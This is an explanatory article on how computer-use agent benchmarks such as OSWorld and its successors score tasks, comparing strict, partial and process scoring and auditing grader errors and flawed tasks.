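# How Computer-Use Agent Benchmarks Are Scored, and Whether the Scores Can Track Progress

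## What a computer-use benchmark is and how it produces a score

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software on a computer, much as a person would. It looks at the screen, moves the mouse, types, and sometimes uses the command line. A computer-use benchmark is a collection of such tasks, plus the software that runs them and checks the results. Each attempt at a task receives a score from 0 to 1. The figure developers quote when they release a new model is the average score across all the tasks, written as a percentage.

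The main example here is OSWorld, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three partner institutions released in April 2024. Many earlier tests of computer-use agents relied on recorded demonstrations, and others ran in a narrow setting such as a handful of websites. Xie, Zhang and colleagues objected in *OSWorld* that a recorded demonstration assumes one right way to do a task, when a real desktop usually offers several. Their benchmark instead lets the agent do the task on a working computer by any method, then checks the resulting state of the computer.

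Nine computer science students built the 369 tasks over more than three months, working roughly 1,800 hours in total. They drew on forums, tutorials, how-to sites and video tips to find things that people really ask about. Of the tasks, 268 use a single program, such as the Chrome browser, the GIMP image editor or one of the LibreOffice office programs, and the other 101 use several.

### One task from start to finish

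Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, illustrates its review of OSWorld with a task whose full instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The task is among the most ordinary in the benchmark, so it is a good example to follow.

Before the agent starts, a script prepares the computer, which is a virtual machine (a complete desktop running as a program on another computer) with Ubuntu Linux as its operating system. The benchmark's software can restore the virtual machine to a saved snapshot, so every attempt starts from the same state and a disastrous attempt does no lasting harm. The script follows a task file, which, according to OSWorld's documentation, contains the instruction, a list of setup actions, and an entry for the grader, the script that inspects the result. The grader's entry names a checking function, what to collect from the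 machine, and usually a reference answer to compare it with. For the slide task, the setup opens a presentation in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint. Xie and colleagues started many tasks partway through someone's work like this because people often want help at that point.

The agent then receives the instruction and a screenshot of the whole screen, and responds with short Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys. The virtual machine runs the code, and the agent receives a new screenshot and responds again. On the slide task, an agent might click the second-to-last thumbnail in the side panel, Shift-click the last one, choose the duplicate command from a menu, and save.

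Each of those clicks needs exact pixel coordinates, and the models of 2024 were bad at supplying them. In one log in *ComputerSD* (2026), the user wanted Impress to save automatically every three minutes. The agent first left-clicked at (251, 68) to open the Tools menu, then clicked the Options entry at (268, 467). Some agents receive an accessibility tree, either alongside screenshots or instead of them. The tree is a structured text description of buttons and labels that an operating system supplies to assistive software.

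The loop stops when the agent returns the word DONE, or FAIL if it judges the task impossible, or when it runs out of steps. A step is one turn of the loop, and the step budget is the largest number of turns that an agent may take. In the 2024 experiments the budget was 15. (A step isn't quite the same thing as a click. The 2024 prompt allowed the model to send several lines of code in one turn.)

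Checking begins only after the agent stops. The benchmark's software does any necessary cleanup, such as saving an open file, then fetches the result and passes it to the grader. For office documents, the grader mostly compares the agent's file with a reference copy or checks one property of the file, such as the page style. The documentation lists a function that compares two slide files, which this task presumably uses. The attempt earns 1 if the agent's presentation matches the reference, and should earn 0 if the agent duplicated only the last slide. The instruction doesn't mention order, so whoever made the reference file had to decide whether to put the two copies together at the end or each beside its original.

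How the agent completes the task doesn't affect its score. An agent that wrote a script to edit the file directly would get the same score of 1 as an agent that clicked through the menus and opened two wrong dialogs first, as long as both produced the correct presentation.

The grader uses different evidence for other tasks. If the user asks to remove Amazon's cookies, it reads the browser's list of cookies. For a task that involves adding addresses to an unsent email, it reads the accessibility tree of the message window. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different checking functions. They also kept 30 tasks that cannot be done, typically because somebody on a forum had asked for a feature that the program lacks. The agent scores 1 on these tasks if it returns FAIL.

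### From single attempts to a percentage

If r₁ is the score on the first task, r₂ the score on the second, and so on up to the number of tasks N, the benchmark score is

score = 100 × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

The number of tasks, N, is 369 in *OSWorld*, or 361 if evaluators leave out the eight that need Google Drive, which often fail to start properly when network addresses change. Evaluators may use either number, according to the project's site. Each task is therefore worth a little under 0.3 percentage points.

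Every OSWorld task counts the same, however long it takes. *OSWorld-Human*, by Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, describes how people solve the tasks, and Epoch AI used its data to describe how long the tasks are. The median task needs six basic actions, such as a click or a text entry. Marking a stack of multiple-choice English exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet needs 104, but counts as much toward the average as a six-action job in an image editor. Only about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions, so an OSWorld score mostly measures how reliably an agent does short jobs.

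Most individual scores are 0 or 1, but Xie and colleagues allowed a fraction for a goal that the agent had partly achieved. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld* entry likewise gives the scale of each task as 0 to 1. Human testers scored 72.36%, which is 267 of the 369 tasks. The best agent of 2024 scored 12.24%, which comes to 45.17 tasks, so its score presumably includes some partial credit.

A benchmark can't show how much agents differ in ability if its tasks are so hard that all the agents score near zero (a floor effect) or so easy that they all score near the maximum (a ceiling effect). OSWorld's floor is somewhat above zero. A program that returned FAIL on every task without looking at the screen would score 8.1%, because it would get full marks on the 30 impossible tasks. Of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024, 21 scored less than that. OSWorld's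 ceiling is probably below 100%, since Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks.

The score also depends on two things outside the tasks. The first is the harness, the software around a model that shows it the screen, passes on its actions and manages its memory. In 2024 the harness gave each model only its three most recent turns. The instructions that go with a harness can also help the model a good deal. In OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information*, a prompt for a test on a shop's administration website identified the menu that led to the customer reviews and included a warning that downloading files wouldn't work.

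A harness can also widen the set of actions. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents ready-made software tools that they could call instead of clicking. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, took one call instead of at least four steps with the mouse. OpenAI's o3 model scored 20.4% with the tools and 8.3% without them, with a limit of 15 steps in both cases.

The step budget matters about as much. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results board, lists o3 at 9.1% with 15 steps, 17.2% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. An agent that opens the wrong menu on its third step can recover with the 97 steps left in a 100-step budget, but may well not with the 12 left in a 15-step budget. So the statement that o3 "scores 23% on OSWorld" omits the step budget, and raising that budget from 15 to 100 more than doubled the score.

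### The scores from 2024 to 2026

The human testers in 2024 were computer science students who were new to both the tasks and the software. Their median time per task was about 112 seconds. They scored 72.36% overall, and an expert in LibreOffice would presumably score higher. The students scored between 70% and 75% in every category of software, while the agents' scores varied much more. GPT-4 got the top agent score, 12.24%, by reading accessibility trees without screenshots. It scored 26.5% on tasks in the code editor and the image editor but 3.6% on office documents, the category that includes the slide task. No agent that worked from screenshots alone scored above 5.8% overall.

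In July 2025 the Hong Kong group, XLANG Lab, replaced the original with a repaired release named OSWorld-Verified. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a team of around ten people spent about two months fixing some 300 reported problems and setting up a service to run other developers' agents under common conditions. The best system at that point scored 60.76%. The table below lists some systems that have held the top score.

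| Date | System | Step budget | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 (original tasks) | GPT-4, reading accessibility trees | 15 | 12.24% |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 150 | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts per task | 100 | 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts per task | 100 | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 80.4% |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 83.6% |
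| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 100 | 90.2% |

Most of these are agentic frameworks, which arrange one or more models into a workflow, often with one model planning and another finding things on the screen. Single models have followed close behind. On 7 August 2026, the leaderboard listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%, each from one run and without a separate channel for writing code.

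The December 2025 entry was the first on the verified board to pass the human figure, but the agent could choose from ten attempts at each task, while the students had one. The students also worked on the 2024 tasks, before the repairs, which makes the comparison looser. The rise from 12% to 90% in a little over two years is far too large to come only from repairs and bigger step budgets, so agents clearly got much better at this sort of task.

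A high score on OSWorld-Verified may not mean that an agent is close to mastering computer use. In June 2026 XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, a separate set of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives the best strict score at launch as 20.6%, which is the share of tasks on which the agent passed every check. The model behind it, Claude Opus 4.8, had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The new tasks still involve slides, but as small parts of larger jobs. In one run described in *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), an agent spent steps 210 to 251 putting a video and some styled text on a single slide. Those 42 steps are nearly three times the 2024 limit for a whole task.

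Longer tasks surely explain much of the drop from 83.5% to 20.6%, but not all of it, because the two benchmarks also give credit for different things. A grader in OSWorld 2.0 tests about 27 conditions per task on average, and the strict score gives no credit to an agent that meets all but one of them. If the score instead counts the conditions met, weighted by importance, the same attempts average 54.8%. Opus 4.8 therefore had three defensible scores in the summer of 2026, each giving a very different impression of the model. Tracking one such score over several years is even harder to do reliably, because models, harnesses, budgets and graders all change. What must a scoring rule do for a rising score to mean rising ability?

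## Deciding what each task pays

One task in OSWorld 2.0 is to file a travel expense claim. The agent has to read a reimbursement policy, find receipts for flights, lodging and a conference fee in an email inbox, compare them with the charges at an online bank, copy an employee number from an old claim, and submit a new claim with supporting documents. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a run in which the agent took 493 steps and submitted a claim with five expense lines and three attachments. The agent made small mistakes about the location for the daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. The run scored 0.76 under one scoring rule and 0 under another.

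Both numbers are reasonable. A finance office might well send the claim back, which would leave the person who delegated it with work to do. But an agent that never opened the inbox could also get 0, and a developer who saw only the two zeros couldn't tell that one agent had nearly finished.

### Three scoring rules

A benchmark score is an average of task scores, so choosing a scoring rule means choosing how to calculate the score r for one task. Suppose the task has m checkpoints, the conditions that the grader tests. Let c₁ be 1 if the first checkpoint passes and 0 if it fails, and so on up to c_m. Let w₁ to w_m be the weights of the checkpoints, which add up to 1. Then two of the rules are

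strict: r = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

partial: r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_m c_m

The product in the strict rule is 1 only if every checkpoint passes. The weights don't affect it, so an agent can fail the whole task by failing a checkpoint that carries 1% of the weight.

The process rule gives credit for subgoals that the agent reaches along the way. If the task has K subgoals, and g₁ is 1 if the agent completed the first of them at any time during the attempt, then

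process: r = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

An agent might fill in every field of a web form correctly, then accidentally reload the page and lose the entries. It would keep credit for the fields under the process rule but get none under the partial rule, because the partial rule's grader checks the computer only after the agent has stopped.

The strict score can never be higher than the partial score on the same attempts. Finished tasks score 1 under both rules, so any difference between the two scores comes from unfinished tasks.

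### How OSWorld 2.0 divides up a task

XLANG Lab moved away from pass/fail scoring because its new tasks were longer. In *OSWorld 2.0*, its researchers argue that pass/fail works for a two-minute job, but on a long one it gives the same score to an agent that makes no meaningful progress and an agent that completes most of the work but misses a final check. They therefore wrote an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task.

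The grader tests all the checkpoints against the final state of the computer, so the order in which the agent satisfied them doesn't matter. An agent can collect the receipts before or after it reads the policy. This preserves the original OSWorld's principle that any working method should count.

For most checkpoints, the grader is code that reads a file or the stored state of a website and checks for a particular value. Code can't easily check whether an edited picture meets a visual requirement or whether an email suits its context, so XLANG Lab uses a language model as the judge for these conditions. The judge answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the team accepted its prompts only after testing them on labelled examples. Model judges determine 11.53% of the total score, and no task depends on them for more than half of its credit.

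People choose the checkpoint weights. Two annotators did each task from start to finish, then checked whether its checkpoints covered the main work and whether the weights looked balanced. They also had to confirm that partial credit went to meaningful progress. These checks are sensible, but they still depend on the annotators' judgement of what is "balanced" and "meaningful".

XLANG Lab's primary result is still the strict score, which counts only complete success. The checkpoints provide a second score.

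*OSWorld 2.0* describes the original benchmark's scoring as binary, which is slightly wrong, since Xie and colleagues allowed fractions for partly achieved goals. The scores from 2024 suggest that some graders did return fractions, because several of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of tasks. The lowest overall score in that year's experiments, 0.99%, comes to 3.65 tasks out of 369, and the best score on the 101 tasks that use several programs, 6.57%, comes to 6.64. The totals don't show how many graders return fractions. Most individual scores are 0 or 1, so an OSWorld score is roughly a success rate.

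### Giving credit for the route

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the process idea to 305 new desktop tasks. The tasks average 9.2 subgoals each (2,814 in total), and the agent has to complete the earlier ones before it can attempt the later ones. They point out that a grader that inspects only the finished product gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth.

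A language model split each task into subgoals and people corrected the result. Annotators then went through recorded runs and noted, for each step, which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This work produced 67,264 human labels and took more than 5,000 hours. That is too slow for testing every new model, so a model judge labels new runs in the same way. It matches the human labels on completion almost as often as a second person does.

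Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. The OSWorld-Pro score is a strict score calculated from process labels, the share of tasks on which the model completed every feasible subgoal. Opus 5 completed 85.6% of the feasible subgoals.

The drop from 83.4% to 75.7% doesn't measure the effect of switching to process scoring, because the tasks changed as well. The new tasks need 3.45 programs on average, against 1.34 in OSWorld, and 79 of them test whether the agent can cope with different Linux versions or desktop interfaces. To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, someone would have to run both kinds of grader on the same attempts.

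The subgoal counts are more informative than a strict score alone, which would make GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 look almost identical. Sol completed every subgoal on 74.8% of tasks, slightly behind Opus 5, but it completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals, well ahead of Opus 5. By a rough calculation, Sol missed about two subgoals per unfinished task and Opus 5 missed about five. This suggests that when Opus 5 gets stuck, it tends to do so earlier in the chain.

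Process scoring has its own drawbacks. Wang and colleagues count a subgoal as complete if at least one step completed it, so an agent that later undoes its work presumably keeps the credit. Each subgoal is also tied to a particular application, which makes the score depend more on the agent's method. An agent that got the right result with a short script might skip several subgoals that a person would complete through the menus.

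An agent can also complete every subgoal without working sensibly. In one run, Opus 5 completed them all but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. Wang and colleagues measure this waste separately. Sol needed 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, while the open-weight model MiniMax M3 needed 21.2.

### How small errors compound

The scoring rule affects the shape of a progress curve as well as its height. Suppose an agent passes each checkpoint with the same probability p, independently of the others. The partial score then averages p, and the strict score for tasks with m checkpoints averages p^m. With 27 checkpoints per task, roughly the number in OSWorld 2.0, the scores are as follows.

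| Chance of passing each checkpoint | Partial score | Strict score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 25% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 58% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 76% |

When an agent's reliability at each checkpoint improves from 0.80 to 0.90, the strict score rises by about 6 points, but an improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 raises it by 70. If reliability improved steadily, someone who watched only the strict score would see almost no change for a long time and then a sharp rise.

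The same arithmetic was central to a 2023 dispute about language models. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked almost completely and larger models suddenly had. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. If an answer to a long sum counts as correct only when every digit is correct, gradual improvement on single digits can look like a sudden ability to add. When they scored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models with a metric that gave credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked much smoother.

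Jason Wei, who led a 2022 paper that popularised the idea of emergence, replied that the strict metric is often the one people care about. He argued that someone who asks for a sum wants the right answer, and that partial credit for a near miss would be arbitrary. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their training loss (their error at predicting text) fell below a threshold. The pattern remained when they used continuous metrics, so the metric can't explain every jump.

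Both sides could be right about computer use. If the strict score rose from 6% to 76% because agents became a little more reliable at each checkpoint, the models themselves would not have changed suddenly. But someone who delegated a stack of expense claims would get far more of them back finished.

### Why real scores don't follow the curve

The calculation assumes that checkpoints are independent and equally hard, but the published results contradict that assumption. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% on OSWorld 2.0. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with that probability, its chance of passing all 27 would have been about one in eleven million, and it should have finished none of the 108 tasks. It finished 20.6% of them, or about 22.

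Two other benchmarks provide paired scores for the same comparison. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 generated tasks in 33 desktop applications, with an average of 6.9 checkpoints each. Checkpoints within a task carry equal weight, so the reward for a task is the fraction passed. GPT-5.4 averaged a reward of 88.4% and fully succeeded on 68.3% of tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduces KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which an agent researches something on the live web and turns its findings into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The best agent tested was Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, running Claude Opus 4.7.

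The table below compares the actual share of tasks completed with a rough prediction, which is the average pass rate raised to the power of the average number of checkpoints (or subgoals, for OSWorld-Pro).

| Benchmark and agent | Checkpoints per task | Average share passed | Complete tasks, predicted | Complete tasks, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.25 | 54.8% | below 0.0001% | 20.6% |
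| KNOWS, Comet | 24.6 | 64.7% | 0.002% | 2.7% |
| OSWorld-Pro, Claude Opus 5 | 9.2 | 85.6% | 24% | 75.7% |
| OpenComputer, GPT-5.4 | 6.9 | 88.4% | 43% | 68.3% |
| OpenComputer, Qwen-3.5-27B | 6.9 | 59.4% | 3% | 32.3% |

The prediction is too low every time, usually by a wide margin. This is partly because tasks differ. For example, an agent that passes every checkpoint on half its tasks and a tenth of the checkpoints on the other half has a partial score of 55% and a strict score of 50%.

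Checkpoints within a task also tend to pass or fail together. In KNOWS, Comet failed 124 checkpoints that inspect the structure of a document, and 84 of those failures came from a single seed task (one that the team could vary to make others). Comet had made a slide deck without the requested structure, so one mistake made a whole group of checkpoints fail. Averages can't separate this effect from differences between tasks, which would take the result of every checkpoint on every task.

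Because of both effects, the strict score should rise more gradually than the compounding table implies, and on OSWorld 2.0 it has. When the benchmark launched, MiniMax M3 had a partial score of 22.3% and a strict score of 4.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 41.5% and 8.3%, and Opus 4.8 had 54.8% and 20.6%. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists later partial and strict scores of 64.1% and 28.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70.2% and 34.7% for Opus 5. The strict score rises faster toward the top, but without a sudden jump. The comparison is loose because Zhu and colleagues copied most of these figures from developers' reports and ran their own system on only 82 of the tasks.

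In their own experiments, they let an agent practise in the software and tracked its partial score on three individual tasks. The partial score could also rise abruptly once the agent had learned to get past a remaining bottleneck. Averaging over many tasks smooths out most of these jumps.

Since no fixed formula converts a partial score into a strict one, a benchmark has to measure both. With both in hand, it is easy to work out how far the agent got on the tasks that it didn't finish. If P is the partial score and S the strict score, both written as fractions, the average credit on unfinished tasks is

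(P − S) / (1 − S)

Opus 4.8 averages 43% on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks it doesn't finish. On OpenComputer, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finish similar shares of the tasks, 68.3% and 64.4%, but GPT-5.4 averages 63% on the rest and Sonnet averages 34%. By this measure, GPT-5.4's failures are mostly near misses, unlike Sonnet's.

### Should unfinished work earn anything?

In KNOWS, Gill and colleagues score the same work in four ways. They sort each task's checkpoints into groups, which this section calls milestones. (They call the groups "checkpoints" and the single conditions "evaluation steps".) One task is to make a seven-slide presentation on the history of video games for 12- and 13-year-olds. It has 22 checkpoints in four milestones: six for the title slide, eight for the content slides, four for the summary slide, and four for the pictures on the content slides.

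Suppose an agent makes one mistake on the title slide, fails everything involving the pictures, and does the rest correctly. In the formulas below, C is the number of milestones, S_j is the number of checkpoints in milestone j, and k_j is the number of those that pass.

| Metric | Formula for one task | Video game example | Comet, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 1 if every k_j = S_j, otherwise 0 | 0% | 2.7% |
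| Average successful checkpoints | number of milestones with k_j = S_j, divided by C | 50% | 35.4% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | sum of k_j / S_j, divided by C | 71% | 70.0% |
| Step fraction | sum of k_j, divided by sum of S_j | 77% | 64.7% |

Comet's work therefore scores anywhere from 2.7% to 70.0%, depending on the metric. Gill and colleagues are wary of the high scores. They show a Comet slide deck that scored 54% on the average checkpoint fraction and 59% on the step fraction, and describe it as a visual mess that nobody could use.

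The most serious objection to partial credit is that a half-finished job may have no value. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent had to model a metal bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a mechanical design program. It scored 0.35 for a model with mostly correct holes and overall dimensions, but a workshop couldn't use the part because the main cylinder had the wrong diameter. A faulty expense claim may be worse than no claim, because someone has to find the errors after the agent has submitted it.

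The usual defense of partial credit is that a developer still needs to know which agent is closer to succeeding. Six of the seven set-ups in KNOWS had a success rate of exactly zero, which is a floor effect. Their share of completed milestones ranged from 6.4% to 21.8%, a difference that would not show without partial credit.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for partial credit. Its agents work at a command line, and 30 of the tasks require them to reproduce the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program from examples. Averaged over models, these tasks score 0.221 under pass/fail and 0.653 on a six-stage progress scale. Li and colleagues conclude that pass/fail scoring often treats hours of useful progress as total failure. The scores show that agents got through much of the scale, but not that their progress was useful. Testing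 that would require someone to take over the unfinished programs and measure how much time the agents' work saved.

Easy checkpoints are another problem, because agents can raise their partial scores by improving at the simple parts of a job while still failing the hard parts. Comet passed 83.2% of the KNOWS checkpoints that require an exact match, such as a particular piece of text, but only 65.2% of those that depend on the positions of objects on a page. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

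Benchmark builders can reduce this problem by removing checkpoints that pass before the agent has done anything, and by running a program that does nothing and publishing its partial score as the floor. The remaining easy checkpoints are part of the job, and passing more of them is real improvement, but it may be little help in predicting when agents will finish the whole job.

OpenComputer gives every checkpoint in a task the same weight, while OSWorld 2.0 relies on its annotators' judgement to set the weights. In KNOWS, the average checkpoint fraction weights each milestone equally, and the step fraction weights each checkpoint equally. Comet's scores on these two measures differ by more than five points for the same work.

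The choice affects the size of the score more than the comparison between agents. Those two KNOWS metrics put all seven set-ups in the same order, and the stricter milestone metric only swaps two neighbours in the middle. So the ranking in KNOWS is fairly robust to the weights, though "70% of the work" shouldn't be taken literally. Publishing the result of every checkpoint would let readers try other weights.

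Some benchmarks use a compromise. Li and colleagues report the share of tasks that score at least 0.95 as well as the share with a perfect score. For GPT-6 Astra, their best model, the figures are 48.1% and 42.9%, a difference of four tasks out of 77. The lower threshold allows trivial slips such as a misplaced comma, but it again depends on the weights. If choosing the right bank account is worth only 5% of the score, an agent that sends the money to the wrong account can still meet the threshold, even though it has failed the task.

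Reporting both scores seems better than looking for a perfect rule between them. Epoch AI does this for OSWorld 2.0, charting the strict score and keeping the partial score in its data. The strict score is the better headline because it corresponds to what a user would recognise as a finished job. The partial score is more useful while strict scores are close to zero. If it rises and the strict score doesn't, agents are getting further into their tasks without finishing more of them.

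The strict score needs very accurate graders, because their errors compound just as an agent's do. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of correct checkpoints at random, an agent that did everything right would score about 76% on tasks with 27 checkpoints.

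## Checking that tasks and graders give the right verdict

One OSWorld task involves the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine reports no battery, so no agent can complete the task, as Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. The 0 from this broken task still counts toward an agent's average, although it has nothing to do with the agent's ability.

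A grader can also mark correct work as failed, which is a false negative. WebArena is a benchmark of tasks on working copies of shops, forums and similar websites. In one task, an agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the grader gave it 0.

The opposite error is a false positive, where the grader gives credit for a bad result. In another OSWorld task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user asks the agent to zoom out a little. The grader checks only that the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

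Broken tasks and false negatives make scores too low, and false positives make them too high. If the record of an attempt lacks screenshots or the final state of a file, nobody can tell afterwards whether the verdict was right.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

Dong and colleagues checked whether agents had really failed in 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They ran no agents themselves. Of these attempts, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from AgentRewardBench, a public collection of recorded web-agent attempts. Those 93 covered four benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (similar tasks that also depend on images), AssistantBench (questions answered from the live web) and WorkArena (administrative work in ServiceNow business software).

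Each attempt received one of four labels: genuine failure, false negative, broken task or unclear. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 attempts using the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were the 74 attempts on which the models had disagreed, either about the verdict or about why the agent failed, and 30 on which they had agreed. Where the two human groups agreed, their answer became the final label. Where they disagreed, a majority vote decided it. The remaining 46 attempts kept the label that both models had chosen.

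| Benchmark | Failures audited | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrongly recorded as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failures were wrongly recorded, with 10.7% being false negatives and 4.7% broken tasks (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). The causes varied by benchmark. WebArena's graders rejected acceptable answers that didn't match the expected text. AssistantBench's problems came from the live web. On one question about places to eat, for example, the agent got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. OSWorld's errors came mostly from graders that didn't recognize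 valid alternative solutions.

WorkArena's graders check particular records and fields in ServiceNow, so correct answers that nobody expected are probably less common. But finding no errors in 24 attempts is not enough to show that its graders are reliable, because the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. WebArena's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%. The estimate for all five benchmarks together is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%.

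The reviewers also disagreed about what counts as an error. On the 104 attempts that everyone labelled, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to Claude to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. The set was deliberately difficult and included every case on which the models had disagreed, so the range would probably be narrower on a random sample.

Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict on 12 attempts and Claude on 13. GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. Many errors are therefore hard to find in a benchmark that publishes only text logs.

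The biggest limitation is that Dong and colleagues didn't audit any passes. If an agent scored 50% and 10.7% of its failures were false negatives, those errors would lower its score by about five points. False positives among its passes could cancel that out, but the audit can't show how many there were.

### Comparing graders with human reviewers

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the net effect of the two kinds of error for one agent on OSWorld-Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 361 tasks, and the benchmark's graders passed 55.9% of the attempts, or about 202. People also judged the attempts. The paper reports how accurate several model judges were when measured against the graders and against the people, and those figures imply that the people counted about 237 successes.

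At least 35 of the roughly 159 recorded failures, more than a fifth, must therefore have been successes. The number would be higher if the people also rejected some of the passes. By the human count, Sonnet should have scored about 66%, ten points higher than recorded. That difference is much bigger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

The human count may itself be too generous, because people miss mistakes when they review long recordings. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge recorded web tasks, then showed them a model judge's verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because they found something in the model's reasoning that they had overlooked. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 attempts that people had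 labelled as successes in AgentRewardBench, and thought 8 were failures. Some of these disagreements may reflect different standards of success rather than oversights, but they still suggest that a manual check of passes is likely to find too few false positives.

### What a review of every OSWorld task found

An audit of attempts finds only the errors that some agent has run into. Epoch AI instead reviewed the tasks, after the repairs of July 2025. One of its researchers inspected all 361 tasks, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. The review's percentages are mostly based on how often the two agreed.

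Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate it says is typical of AI benchmarks. Some reference answers are wrong. In one task, the agent has to fill the gaps in a table with the average and then find the "medium price". The reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27.

Other graders are too strict. In one task, the user wants to see rental cars at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader also requires a time of noon on both days, which is not in the instruction. The zoom task's grader is too lax.

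Some instructions are ambiguous. In one, a user complains that Chrome always opens a particular website and asks, "What should I do?" The natural response is advice, but an agent that only gives advice fails. Another refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" of films, and the reviewers couldn't work out which list this was.

Many more tasks have instructions that are ambiguous but not impossible to follow. One asks the agent to align the first text box on three slides to the right, centre and left respectively, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides the box belongs to a group, so "the first textbox" might mean the whole group. One reviewer thought the task was fatally ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer.

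Epoch AI couldn't determine how many tasks are ambiguous, but reasoned that at most 28% are, because human testers in 2024 succeeded on 72%. That limit applies only to ambiguities that made the testers fail, and they may have guessed correctly on other ambiguous tasks. An agent can have all the necessary computer skills and still fail because it chose the other reasonable interpretation. Guessing sensibly is useful in an assistant, but it isn't the skill most people think OSWorld measures.

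Agents can also pass some tasks by writing code. About 15% of the tasks, such as forcing a frozen word processor to quit from the command line, need only a terminal, the text window for typing commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts, for instance to fill blank spreadsheet cells with the value above. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes downloaded a Python package for editing spreadsheets even though its harness included no tool for running code. These passes are legitimate because the agent did what the user wanted, but a higher score may come from better scripting rather than better use of a GUI.

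About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, so a valid task can break even if the benchmark doesn't change. The grader for one task, finding a cheap hotel in New York, looks for elements at exact positions in the code of a TripAdvisor page. If TripAdvisor reorganises the page, every agent will fail the task.

XLANG Lab has kept repairing the benchmark, which improves the verdicts but makes scores from different dates harder to compare. The July 2025 release changed most of the instructions and graders, and the lab had changed roughly another 10% of the instructions by the time of the review.

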